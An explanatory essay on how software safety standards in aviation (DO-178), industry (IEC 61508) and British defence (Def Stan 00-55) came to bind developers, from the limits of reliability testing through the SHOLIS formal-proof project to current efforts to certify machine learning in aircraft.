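# When safety engineers keep their influence over fast-moving technology: software safety standards in aviation, defence, rail and cars, and what they suggest for AI

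## What does it mean for a software safety standard to bind?

A software safety standard is a written set of requirements for developing, checking and documenting software that can cause death or injury. Engineers have been writing such standards since about 1980 for aircraft, weapons, railway signalling, factory machinery and cars, but some have been enforced much more strictly than others. An airliner cannot get the certificate it needs to carry passengers if its software doesn't follow the aviation standard, DO-178. The US Department of Defense required its programmes to write software in a single language, Ada, but many used other languages without penalty.

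On paper, the Ada rule was stricter than the aviation document because it was an order. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has described the aviation document as "a means, but not the only means" of getting software approved, as the computer scientist John Rushby quotes in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011). So the wording of a standard is a poor guide to whether developers will follow it. The question here is what does make them follow it, and whether the answer is useful to people now writing safety rules for AI.

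### Why testing is not enough

Mechanical parts wear out, and engineers can estimate how often by running many of them until they break. Software instead fails because somebody specified, designed or coded it wrongly, and the fault is in the program from its first day. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, points out that such a failure is certain whenever the right circumstances arise. Engineers can still speak of a failure rate for software because chance determines only when those circumstances arise.

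Aviation demands a very low failure rate. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten ways of failing that could destroy the aircraft, there are a hundred such failures to prevent. For none of them to happen in the life of the fleet, each must have a probability of about one in a billion per hour.

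To observe one failure per billion hours, a tester has to run a system for about a billion hours, or 114,000 years. Even a failure-free run of that length would be weak evidence. With a constant failure rate λ, the chance of seeing no failure in time *t* is e^(−λt), so a system that fails exactly once per billion hours on average has a 37% chance of completing the test without failure. For 99% confidence, the test must last about 4.6 times as long, or some 525,000 years. Testing takes decades even for much weaker claims. The chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* applies the same multiplier to a claim of 100,000 hours without failure, the lowest that the main industrial standard recognises for critical hardware, and arrives at nearly 500,000 failure-free hours, or 57 years.

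Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, examined some obvious ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One is to run many copies at once. Their example set a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, ten times stricter than the one in the calculation above. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait for the first failure was still 114 years. Another is to track how the failure rate drops as programmers remove bugs, and extrapolate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to under 0.001 after the sixth. On that trend, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

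One proposal was to have separate teams write several versions of the same program and take a vote among their outputs. If three versions each fail once in a thousand times, and fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence by having 27 versions of a program written and running them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence allows, because programmers working separately make some of the same mistakes.

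Testing is still useful. Rushby puts its practical limit at a failure probability of about one in ten thousand, and assessors have used statistical testing on a nuclear reactor's protection system. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that a system which receives one input a month, and which testers can run quickly, would need only 16 days of testing. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), writing from a British defence laboratory, argues that when reliability can be measured, merely following a standard may mean missing chances to reduce risk. Testing is least practical for software that acts many times a second and must almost never be wrong, such as flight controls.

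### What standards ask for instead

If nobody can measure the result, the remaining option is to look at the work. According to lecture slides from SRI International (1994), Rushby's institute, a developer at these levels cannot give evidence of "how well you've done" and instead gives evidence of "how hard you tried". A standard records what a committee of experts agreed would count as trying hard enough. Rushby describes the committee as building a generic argument for the safety of a whole class of systems, but usually publishing only the list of required evidence. For an unusual system, the list may require pointless work in one place and too little in another, and without the argument these problems may go unnoticed.

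How hard a developer must try depends on the integrity level, a grade that reflects how bad a failure would be. The International Electrotechnical Commission's basic guide, IEC (2004), gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which operators lift to clean it. Engineers first use hazard analysis to define the safety function. When the cover rises by 5 mm, the motor must lose power and a brake must stop the blade within one second. They then set the level by assessing how badly the blade could injure an operator and how often operators lift the cover. In this example, the result is safety integrity level (SIL) 2, on a scale from 1 to 4. Aviation grades its software from E up to A, and the car industry from ASIL A up to ASIL D.

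For systems that work continuously, SIL 1 corresponds to one dangerous failure in 100,000 to a million hours, and each further level is ten times stricter. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), accepts no claim better than one dangerous failure per billion hours, even at the highest level.

The levels stand for failure rates, but the standards require a set of activities at each level. DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the aviation standard, listed 57 objectives for Level C software, 65 for Level B and 66 for Level A. The failures these levels guard against are meant to occur no more than about once in a hundred thousand hours, ten million hours and a billion hours respectively. It is not obvious why eight more objectives should make software a hundred times more reliable, or why adding one more should do the same again.

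The best available answer, which Rushby takes from the statistician Bev Littlewood, is that the extra work raises the probability that the software contains no dangerous fault at all. Perfect software never fails, so the chance that a program fails cannot exceed the chance that it is imperfect:

P(fails) = P(fails | imperfect) × P(imperfect) ≤ P(imperfect)

That explains the grading, but someone still has to judge the probability of imperfection. The US government engineer Van Eikema Hommes (2016) compared six standards in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* and concluded that severity alone can serve as the measure of risk for software, as it does in aviation.

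Process evidence concerns how the work was done, such as who was qualified, which reviews took place and which coding rules the team followed. Product evidence concerns the software itself, such as test results or a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Most standards require some of each, but they differ in how much they dictate. A prescriptive standard specifies the methods, while one based on objectives, like DO-178, specifies what the developer must achieve and leaves the method open. Process evidence has a well-known weakness. According to the book chapter *The Use of Formal Methods*, there is "no reliably-demonstrated causal connection" between process methods and product quality, because quality depends on how well people did the work as well as on whether they did it.

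A safety case is meant to address this difficulty by writing down the missing argument, a structured one backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer chooses the methods, within limits, and has to persuade an assessor. Rushby sees three advantages: the case fits the system, it leaves room for new techniques, and it can cost less because it avoids unnecessary work. But a committee that draws on decades of accident reports may well be harder to fool than a single assessor reading a novel argument.

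### The general standard: IEC 61508

Much of the vocabulary above comes from IEC 61508, a general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions. HSE issued guidance on programmable safety systems in 1987, and David Lewis, writing in a risk-management magazine, says it played a major part in developing IEC 61508. The current edition, IEC (2010), replaced the first edition from 1998.

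IEC 61508 has seven parts, the third of which deals with software. It covers a system's whole life, from the first concept through hazard analysis, design and operation to disposal. Engineers can apply it directly, and it is also meant as a basis for committees writing standards for particular industries. EE World's comparison of such standards notes that the railway software standard EN 50128 has its own integrity levels, and iTeh Standards' catalogue page for *IEC 61508-1:2010* lists the car industry's ISO 26262 among the standards derived from IEC 61508.

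Revisions to IEC 61508 are slow. The third edition is expected in early 2027, about seventeen years after the second, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Voting on part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*. The new text clarifies how AI falls within the standard's scope, but its requirements on AI, human factors and security cover only the hazard and risk analysis, and it refers to outside guidance for the rest.

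### Where the force comes from

A standard is only a document, and a developer who follows it at some expense usually does so because of pressure from something else. That pressure can come from six sources.

Statute is the most direct way to make a safety standard binding. Of the six standards that Van Eikema Hommes compared, only the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards are regulations, and they set minimum performance for the vehicle. ISO 26262 is voluntary. A standard can also bind through a gate, which is a required approval, such as a certificate or licence, without which nobody may lawfully sell or use the product. Unlike a plain statute, a gate requires the developer to satisfy the authority before earning anything from the product. A purchase contract can bind any supplier who wants the sale. For example, the US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, is required practice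 for vehicles designed for the military.

A standard can bind through liability once a product has caused harm. Spyrosoft, a software firm, warns that European manufacturers who neglect IEC 61508 could lose the defence that their product matched the state of the art. The warning is plausible, but it rests on a 2001 directive that the EU has since replaced, and Spyrosoft sells development services. Insurers could have a similar effect by charging more for a product developed outside the standard or refusing to cover it.

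The last source is professional habit. Rushby observes that few companies build aircraft systems and that most have long experience and a safety culture, so they tend to embrace the practices in a standard and not just meet its literal requirements. Habit may also partly explain why developers of complex, highly critical systems widely use IEC 61508. The software firm Gofore notes in *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) that the standard is not harmonised under any EU directive, so following it gives a manufacturer no legal presumption of meeting European law.

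These sources mix in British practice. British law obliges employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, without naming a software standard. When IEC 61508 appeared, Lewis reported that HSE would use it as a reference for judging what was reasonably practicable. This gave a voluntary document some of the force of a legal duty, though how much was open to argument. At a seminar covered in Process Engineering's *Safety standards*, one delegate complained that some inspectors were treating it as "a de facto regulation", even for installations they had already passed. Felix Redmill of Newcastle University replied that HSE did not demand the standard or give particular credit for using it. Compliance does not guarantee approval either. According to a guide for assessors from The 61508 Association (2023), HSE's part in the scheme does not commit any inspector to accepting an assessment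 as sufficient evidence that software is safe.

### Binding and bypass

A standard binds when developers do what it requires even if this takes more time, costs more money or means dropping features. If a standard requires only what developers already do, they will comply fully, but their compliance will not show whether the standard influences them. The useful evidence comes from cases in which developers missed a deadline, increased a budget or dropped a feature to meet the standard.

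Developers who escape a standard bypass it, and they do so in four ways:

- They ignore it. A Pentagon programme manager chooses another language over Ada and asks nobody.
- They obtain a waiver. The same manager applies for an exemption and gets one.
- They see it withdrawn or weakened. Britain's defence ministry demanded mathematical proof for its most critical software, and later dropped the demand.
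- They meet it only on paper. The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had a safety case. After one crashed in 2006, an independent review found the document worthless.

Developers who use a different method that the regulator has examined and accepted are not bypassing the standard, because they still have to show that the result is as good. Weakening is harder to judge, since committees sometimes delete a requirement because it never did any good, and to outsiders that looks the same as giving in to industry. Knowing who asked for the change and what replaced the old text helps to tell the two apart. Paper compliance is the hardest to detect, because the files of a careful team and a cynical one can look alike until somebody competent reads them.

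That somebody usually belongs to what can loosely be called a safety engineering community. It includes the committee members who draft the standards, the independent assessors who judge the evidence, specialists inside regulators, the staff of test establishments such as Germany's TÜV organisations, and academics. These roles often overlap. The 61508 Association nominates members to the British committee that contributes to the international one, and it also publishes guidance for the assessors who apply the resulting standard. Public money partly funded an earlier edition of its software guide. Such people can keep a standard in use for decades, but they can also all make the same mistake.

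Whether a standard keeps its influence is a separate question from whether it is right, and testing cannot easily settle the second. Butler and Finelli point out that no experiment can establish that a particular way of developing software produces systems of the very highest reliability, because measuring the reliability of those systems would take an impractical amount of testing. A committee therefore cannot prove its standard right in the way a drug company can prove a drug effective. Even an excellent safety record may have other causes. The sociologist John Downer argues in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) that the tests and calculations behind an airliner's approval could not by themselves justify regulators' confidence in them. He attributes the accuracy of the predictions to manufacturers changing their designs slowly and studying every accident, which makes each airliner's service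 record a good guide to the safety of the next. If he is right, developers can follow a standard faithfully for forty years with excellent results, even though much of the safety comes from other practices.

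## Why could aircraft makers not avoid the aviation software standard?

No law requires aircraft makers to follow DO-178. They follow it because they cannot sell an airliner without a certificate, and every other way of getting the airliner's software approved is harder. Even so, DO-178 took ten years and three editions to become clear enough for developers to know what they had to do.

### Four editions

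In May 1980, RTCA, a non-profit company that advises the US government on aviation electronics, formed a committee on avionics software. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, formed a working group the same year. The two groups of volunteers agreed on common guidance, which RTCA published as DO-178 in January 1982. In *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, the Boeing engineer Elliott (2011) describes this first edition as a set of best practices with no specific objectives. It classed software as critical, essential or non-essential, and applicants had to meet its "intent". It did not cover the development process or make clear which documents the authorities needed to see, and the industry soon agreed that it needed revising.

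In 1985, DO-178A added rigorous requirements for the process and its documentation. Many companies were just starting to put software into avionics and had little idea how to satisfy them, and authorities in different regions applied the text differently. Elliott recalls that entire projects failed because applicants and authorities were so far apart. The companies evidently had no way around the authorities, so they had to meet the standard even while its requirements were unclear.

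The committees worked on DO-178B from 1989 to 1992. It introduced the five levels from A to E, put much more weight on testing software against its requirements, defined the process more strictly and required more documents. These changes seem to have cleared up much of the confusion. Engineers at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory used the standard on a module that feeds flight data to cockpit displays. *Safety and commercial realities in an avionics application* (Kesseler and van de Sluis, 1998) reports that the text was clear enough for a first-time developer to work out a compliant process without outside help. The laboratory's plans needed only minor changes, though its customer knew certification well.

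By 2004 both the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wanted another revision, partly to deal with newer techniques. A joint committee first met in London in 2005, and DO-178C came out in December 2011, according to AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?*. The committee put most of the new material into supplements on model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods (using mathematics to specify software and prove that it meets the specification). A separate document covers developers' software tools.

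### From a hazard to a test

Engineers set a program's level by assessing the whole aircraft. They list what each system does and work out what would happen if it failed. A system can fail by doing the wrong thing or by acting when it shouldn't, and Rushby notes that these failures are often more serious than a system stopping.

On the Dutch module, the software that handled pitch, roll and heading was Level A, because pilots flying in cloud have to rely on those readings. Software for a radio navigation aid was Level B, and software for the flight plan was Level D. Engineers can also reduce a risk by changing the design. The Dutch design, for example, had two modules and duplicate sensors, so the crew could switch away from a faulty one. But software compared the sensors and carried out the switch, so that software was itself critical to safety.

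The levels are as follows, with examples from Elliott:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Example | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The aircraft may crash | Reserve fuel does not reach the wing tanks and the engines stop | 71 |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to some people aboard, or a crew under severe strain | Lufthansa Flight 2904, which overran a runway in 1993 | 69 |
| C | Significant, but nobody dies | The cabin fills with fire-suppression gas when there is no fire | 62 |
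| D | Noticeable | A database of navigation aids becomes unavailable and the crew changes route | 26 |
| E | None | An emergency beacon fails | 0 |

Typical objectives are to write a plan, review a design, or trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Somebody other than the developer must carry out about 30 of the checks at Level A, but only a handful at Level C.

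DO-178 assigns no failure probability to software, but people often read its levels as failure rates, so that Level A would mean software that fails less than once in a billion hours. That figure comes from guidance on the aircraft regulations, which offers it as an aid to judging whether a catastrophic failure is improbable enough. Kesseler and van de Sluis, for example, copied the definitions of the levels word for word from DO-178B and added the regulations' probabilities underneath. They said so, but anyone who skipped that sentence would think the numbers came from the standard.

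The best-known objective at Level A is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Suppose an aircraft's engines may go into reverse thrust only if there is weight on the wheels and, in addition, either the wheels are spinning or the altimeter reads under ten feet. This decision has three conditions, each true or false, so there are eight possible combinations. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself, and four are enough:

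| Test | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Under ten feet | Reverse thrust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the weight on the wheels, tests 1 and 3 only in whether the wheels are spinning, and tests 3 and 4 only in the altitude, and the outcome changes in each pair. If a programmer had forgotten the altimeter, test 4 would expose the mistake. Tests 1 and 2 alone would not, even though they produce both outcomes. The number of tests avoided grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC can need as few as 11 tests.

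Engineers have to derive the tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code they cover. Rushby points out that this serves two purposes besides thorough testing. It checks that the requirements are about as detailed as the code, since otherwise the tests could not cover every branch. It also reveals code that should not be there, since no test will reach a branch that no requirement calls for.

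### A voluntary document with no easy alternative

The FAA recognises DO-178 through an advisory circular, AC 20-115, and EASA does so through a parallel document, AMC 20-115. Both authorities treat the standard as one acceptable means of compliance. At the start of a project, the authority and the aircraft maker agree on which regulations apply, and the maker proposes how it will meet them.

A maker that proposes an alternative to DO-178 has to show that it satisfies the intent of the objectives it replaces, but the committees did not write down the intent of most objectives. A company that offered another kind of thorough testing in place of MC/DC might satisfy the obvious purpose and miss the other two. Elliott's list of DO-178B's problems includes the complaint that MC/DC is so specific that no alternative is feasible. Complying is cheaper for most companies than arguing for an alternative.

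Suppliers cannot avoid the standard by getting their software approved separately, because authorities approve software only as part of an aircraft, an engine or similar equipment. Going to another country would gain them little. Each country decides for itself whether an aircraft is airworthy, but *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) records that authorities around the world have accepted DO-178B since 1992. Kesseler and van de Sluis credit the standard with giving competitors a "level playing field". That probably also reduces resistance, since a company that pays for the extra work knows that its rivals are paying too.

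The Dutch engineers found that this left them little room when they came under commercial pressure. Their customer, which was developing the displays at the same time, asked them to put everyone on producing early versions of the module. They delivered four, dealt with about 150 changes to the system requirements and got useful comments from pilots. But they still had to update the documents, verify the software and run all the MC/DC tests afterwards. The rework was costly, delayed certification and risked invalidating flight trials already completed. Kesseler and van de Sluis could not tell whether the rush had saved any time overall.

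### Who does the checking

Checking all this takes many people. European authorities charge applicants for the work. The FAA does not charge, and relies instead on designated engineering representatives. It approves them, but manufacturers employ most of them. The representatives follow a project throughout and hold formal reviews at set stages.

According to *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009), the number of designees per FAA certification employee rose from about three in 1980 to eleven in 1992. Congressional auditors found in 1993 that designees were doing 90 to 95% of the regulatory work. The FAA delegated almost all the certification work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system because its own staff did not know the system well enough to say how to test it.

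Downer thinks more money would not solve this, because even simple tests depend on judgements that need close knowledge of the machine. In one test, engineers fire birds from a cannon into a running engine. The FAA chose a speed of 200 knots because it believes faster birds would put less stress on the fan blades, but a pilots' association doubts this. The people best able to settle such questions are usually those who build engines. The FAA therefore assesses the engineers as well as their work. It chooses and trains designees, and decides whether they are competent and honest enough to trust. Downer calls this "second-order" regulation.

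Designees report to the regulator but are paid by the manufacturer, an obvious potential conflict of interest. Official reviews have mostly dismissed this concern, arguing that manufacturers want safe aircraft as much as the regulator does. The usual example is McDonnell Douglas, whose DC-10 had a string of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s. Airlines cancelled their options to buy more, and the company eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds this argument credible but incomplete. Manufacturers stake the whole company on a new design, so they have strong reasons to want quick approval, and if self-interest were enough, certification would be unnecessary. He was writing before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which greatly strengthened the case against delegation.

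The designees' judgement is more reliable when they have seen most of a design before. They usually have, because airliners change slowly, which Downer calls "design stability". For example, fly-by-wire controls, which replace mechanical links between pilot and wing with electronic signals, save weight and therefore fuel. Manufacturers still waited until military aircraft had used them for decades before putting them in airliners.

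He calls the industry's way of learning from accidents "recursive practice". Two De Havilland Comets broke up in the 1950s because cracks started at the corners of their square windows, a problem that pressure tests had failed to reveal. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. The two habits depend on each other. A lesson about windows helps only if the next aircraft is built in much the same way, and rare faults tend to appear only after a large fleet has flown for a long time.

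Concorde had neither advantage, because its wings, alloys and cruising height were all new to civil aviation and only 14 aircraft entered service. They made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, a rate Downer calculates as roughly ten times worse than that of ordinary airliners. A single crash is weak evidence for a rate, but it fits his argument that certification is much less reliable for unfamiliar designs. Concorde was certified, but he believes regulators would probably have refused it if Britain and France had not invested so much political capital in the project.

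### What compliance costs

Much of the expense comes from producing evidence. According to the practitioner Leslie Johnson, every document, review, analysis and test needs a record showing that somebody checked it for accuracy and completeness. Tools need checking too. When the Dutch team examined a commercial program for enforcing coding rules, it found that the supplier did not properly track the program's versions, although the product had been on sale for at least five years and had hundreds of customers.

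The rules also discourage developers from reusing code. Elliott gives the example of a standard component for storing data that has three functions, when a particular program uses only two. Under DO-178B the third function is dead code, even though it is harmless and other programs need it.

The standard is revised slowly, and DO-178C came 19 years after DO-178B. Rushby argues that this pace suits aircraft, whose generations are 10 or 20 years apart, but that methods of writing software change much faster. The clearest example of this mismatch is the dispute over object-oriented programming. In this style, programmers define a general class of object and then more specialised subclasses, which inherit its functions and can replace them with their own versions. This makes large programs easier to organise, but it can be hard to tell from the text of a program which version of a function will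 run.

Elliott illustrates the danger with a class that controls speed and has a function for adjusting it. Other code relies on the speed being above zero after an increase. A programmer then writes a subclass that manages the speed automatically, and disables the adjusting function because it no longer seems necessary. When code written for the original class calls the function to increase the speed, the speed stays at zero. The program then crashes when it calculates a journey time, because it divides the distance by zero.

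Engineers from NASA, Boeing and other organisations began a handbook on the subject in 2000 and abandoned it in 2005. The DO-178C committee gave the handbook to a subgroup, expecting it to need only correction and expansion, but the members argued for two years and made little progress. New people took over, discarded the handbook and started again from the theory of programming languages. They adopted a rule, which the speed controller breaks, that anything provable about objects of a class must also hold for objects of its subclasses.

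The committee approved the supplement in October 2009, but opponents were still attacking it a year later, at what should have been the final meeting. Elliott was on the committee, and his account is no doubt partisan. Still, about eleven years passed between the start of the handbook and the publication of DO-178C, and for part of that time the arguments were about a real hazard.

### Machine learning

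Machine learning is a much bigger problem for DO-178, because engineers train a neural network on data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot trace the resulting large set of numbers back to individual requirements. Coverage testing also becomes uninformative. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aircraft and avionics manufacturers, explains that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on the subject also acknowledges that the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

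EASA chose to write general guidance before approving applications. Its method, which it calls learning assurance, extends the usual checks to the training data and the training process. Developers must show, for example, that the data represent the conditions in which the system will operate, and that the network performs well on data it has not seen. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only networks that stay fixed after training on labelled examples, and none in Level A or B functions.

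In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. The specifications cover systems that assist people or work alongside them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, a draft concept paper extended EASA's guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to systems that work with little or no human intervention. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities in September that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

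The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, requires AI to be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation, and the agency intends to start with systems that no longer learn once in service. Weitering (2024) noted in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that the FAA's roadmap gives no dates, whereas EASA's anticipates fully autonomous airliners around 2050.

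One early case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins deliberately chose a Level D function, in which a bad recommendation would do little harm. It described the network, its operating conditions and its training data to the FAA, and supplied the test results. They then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing regulations, and the FAA recorded the agreement in a formal paper. Flight controls would be much harder to approve than an altitude adviser. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a final report published in June 2026 on research that ended in 2024, still described uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

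The industry is also writing a counterpart to DO-178 for machine learning. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019, known as G-34 in America and WG-114 in Europe. It began by examining why existing standards, in the words of SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, "cannot be reliably used" for AI. The first ballot on its draft standard, ARP6983/ED-324, drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which gave a publication target of June 2026. By late October the document was still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed a new target of 31 December. The first edition will cover only networks that do not change in service, and only up to Level C, so a company that wants to put a neural network in an airliner's flight controls will still have no accepted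 standard to follow.

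## Why did Britain's defence ministry drop its demand for mathematical proof?

In 1991 Britain's Ministry of Defence began requiring suppliers to prove mathematically that their most critical software met its specification. This went well beyond DO-178, which relies mainly on reviews and tests even at Level A. The ministry declared the standard that set this requirement, Def Stan 00-55, obsolete in 2005. By then Praxis, a British software company, had shown on a real system that the standard could be met at a reasonable cost. But much of the defence industry disliked it, and it bound suppliers only when the ministry wrote it into a contract.

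### From draft to interim standard

Work on the standard began inside the ministry in the early 1980s, according to Tierney (1991), in *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*. The ministry already had some of the necessary expertise at its radar research establishment in Malvern, where mathematicians had developed ways to analyse a program's text without running it. Jones and Thomas (2022), in *The Development and Deployment of Formal Methods in the UK*, trace two commercial products to this research. One was MALPAS, a set of analysis tools. The other became SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada language with tools for proving things about programs.

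In April 1989 a member of parliament asked whether the new standard would make formal methods compulsory. The minister replied that consultation would determine how far it would do so (Hansard, 1989). The draft published in May required formal specification and formal verification of all safety-critical software. Several defence companies tried to persuade the ministry to withdraw it, but the ministry issued it as an interim standard on 5 April 1991.

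Peter Amey, an engineer who later worked for Praxis, attended the launch at Malvern. Amey (2004) recalls in *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully* that industry representatives "queued up to explain that it wouldn't work" but suggested no other way to improve software. Praxis sold formal methods, so he was hardly neutral, but his account fits the companies' earlier lobbying.

### What a supplier had to do

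A supplier first applied a companion standard, Def Stan 00-56, which covered hazard analysis and graded software from SIL 1 to SIL 4. For safety-critical software, 00-55 then required the supplier to write the specification and design in mathematical notation and to give formal arguments connecting the specification to the design and the design to the code. The supplier still had to test the finished program.

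The standard also covered how to organise the work. The guidance volume, the Ministry of Defence's *DEFSTAN 00-55(PT2)/1(1991)* (1991), has separate chapters on the design team, the team that checks its work and an independent safety auditor. Suppliers had to write a safety plan, keep a log of safety records and complete a certificate for the software.

Attempting a proof can reveal a mistake before anybody has written code. Suppose a specification requires that pressing a button raises a setting by one, and also that the setting never exceeds ten. An engineer who tries to prove that the button's operation is possible in every permitted state will fail, because the two requirements contradict each other when the setting is already ten. The specification is missing a rule for what should happen at the limit, and without the attempted proof a programmer would have had to guess one.

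### The helicopter-landing system

The ministry made the interim standard mandatory for the Ship Helicopter Operating Limits Information System (SHOLIS). Each type of helicopter has its own wind and sea limits for landing safely on a ship. SHOLIS stores these limits, compares them with sensor readings and raises an alarm when conditions exceed them. Praxis wrote the software as a subcontractor.

The project began in 1993. King, Hammond and colleagues wrote in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (2000) that they believed it was the first completed under the standard's 1991 text. If they were right, very few projects can have attempted full compliance in the standard's first years.

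The engineers turned more than 4,000 requirements into a 300-page specification, partly in English and partly in Z, a notation based on set theory. They wrote about 150 proofs about the specification and design. They then wrote the program in SPARK and annotated each critical procedure with what could be assumed when it started and what had to be true when it finished. From the code and annotations, a tool generated about 9,000 small theorems. About 5,900 of them were meant to show that no error, such as dividing by zero, could stop the program. Another tool proved 6,800 of the 9,000 automatically, and the engineers dealt with nearly all the rest using an interactive proof assistant. The program ran to 27,000 lines and the annotations to 74,000.

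The whole project took 19 person-years and the team recorded 330 faults. An earlier paper, King, Hammond and colleagues' *The Value of Verification* (1999), gives the share of faults that each kind of check found and the share of effort it took:

| Check | Faults found | Effort | Faults found per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the specification and design | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| Tests of separate pieces of the program | 16% | 25% | 0.6 |
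| Tests of the pieces together | 1% | 1% | 1.0 |
| Proofs about the code | 5.5% | 4% | 1.4 |
| Tests of the whole system | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |

For the same effort, proofs about the specification and design found ten times as many faults as tests of separate pieces of the software. The proofs came first, when there were more faults to find. But another team was studying the same specification at the same time to write test cases, and with similar effort it found four faults in the specification while the provers found 50. King and colleagues think the provers did better because they had to understand the specification more deeply.

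The engineers did most of the code proofs after much of the testing, and still found a serious fault. One path through the program broke a rule that was supposed to always hold. Once the developer understood the problem, he could reproduce it by pressing a few buttons.

Proof also missed some errors and problems. Tests found rounding errors, which the proof tools could not represent, in two small but critical calculations. Amey adds that some problems did not appear until acceptance testing. For example, the system had to keep working while somebody removed and replaced circuit boards, a requirement that Z cannot express. He writes that by 2004 nobody had reported an error in sea trials or early service.

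SHOLIS is good evidence that suppliers could meet the standard, but weaker evidence that proof is generally better value than testing. It was only one project, its software had a simple design and ran as a single process on one processor, and nobody had compared how serious the faults were. Three of the four authors worked for Praxis. A separate team at Praxis reviewed the proofs, but the ministry inspected none of them itself, so a less careful supplier might have got away with much worse work.

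### Were the critics right?

The companies complained mainly that the standard required more formality than the technology of the time could support. Some of the standard's sympathisers also had doubts about the tools. In *Testing*, published just before the interim standard appeared, Ould (1991) of Praxis compared its testing requirements with what was then possible and set a challenge for developers of methods and tools. Chapman (2016), one of the SHOLIS engineers, recalls in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 44, Issue 32* running the proofs on a single workstation that he thinks the whole company shared.

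Skilled people were scarce as well. The four engineers who did the SHOLIS proofs were all experienced mathematicians and software engineers who had worked with formal methods for several years. Jones and Thomas, who strongly favour formal methods, think the biggest difficulty for early users was probably the shortage of people with a broad enough grounding in theory. In five days, Praxis could teach a computer science graduate to read a formal specification, but learning to write a good one took experience on a real project.

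Even a company that acquired these skills could lose them. From 1981 to 1993, researchers at Oxford helped IBM to use Z on CICS, a large program that processes transactions for banks and retailers. The work won a Queen's Award in 1992, although one fairly senior manager had said during the project, "I hate mathematics". When some of the participants met again in 2011, they found little trace of Z at IBM's laboratory. Two of them blamed this on some supporters moving to other jobs and less enthusiastic managers taking over.

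The argument over cost is harder to settle. Barroca and McDermid's *Formal methods* reports critics' view that the expense severely limited the usefulness of formal methods, while advocates said the methods saved money. Amey's best example is the mission computer of the Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft, which had to meet DO-178B at Level A. Lockheed wrote the program in SPARK. Amey puts the quality of the code at ten to a hundred times that of comparable software, and the development cost at a quarter of what the company expected. Most of the saving came from finding fewer bugs in testing, because each correction at Level A requires expensive retesting.

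He also cites a display system that Praxis built for air traffic controllers at London's airports. It had about 0.75 faults per thousand lines of code, while similar systems had nearly ten times as many, and it took no more work per line to build. Two academics who later examined the project's records agreed, with many reservations, that formal methods can contribute to very reliable code.

An advocate selected these successes, and the teams were unusually capable, so the examples cannot show what an ordinary defence contractor would have spent. But they make it unlikely that the requirement was as unworkable as the companies said in 1991. The critics had a stronger argument about skills, because the ministry could require proof in contracts much faster than the industry could train people to do it.

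Good results did not always win customers either. The US National Security Agency found no faults in a trial system it commissioned from Praxis and said the team was the most productive it had ever seen, but it gave Praxis no further projects.

### Keeping proof optional

Companies had more success in the international committees. IEC 61508 recommends formal methods for software at SIL 4 but does not require them. According to Jones and Thomas, major European companies have blocked attempts to make them mandatory each time the standard has come up for revision. The ministry could publish despite the companies' objections, as it did in 1991, but a committee that works by agreement has much less freedom to do that.

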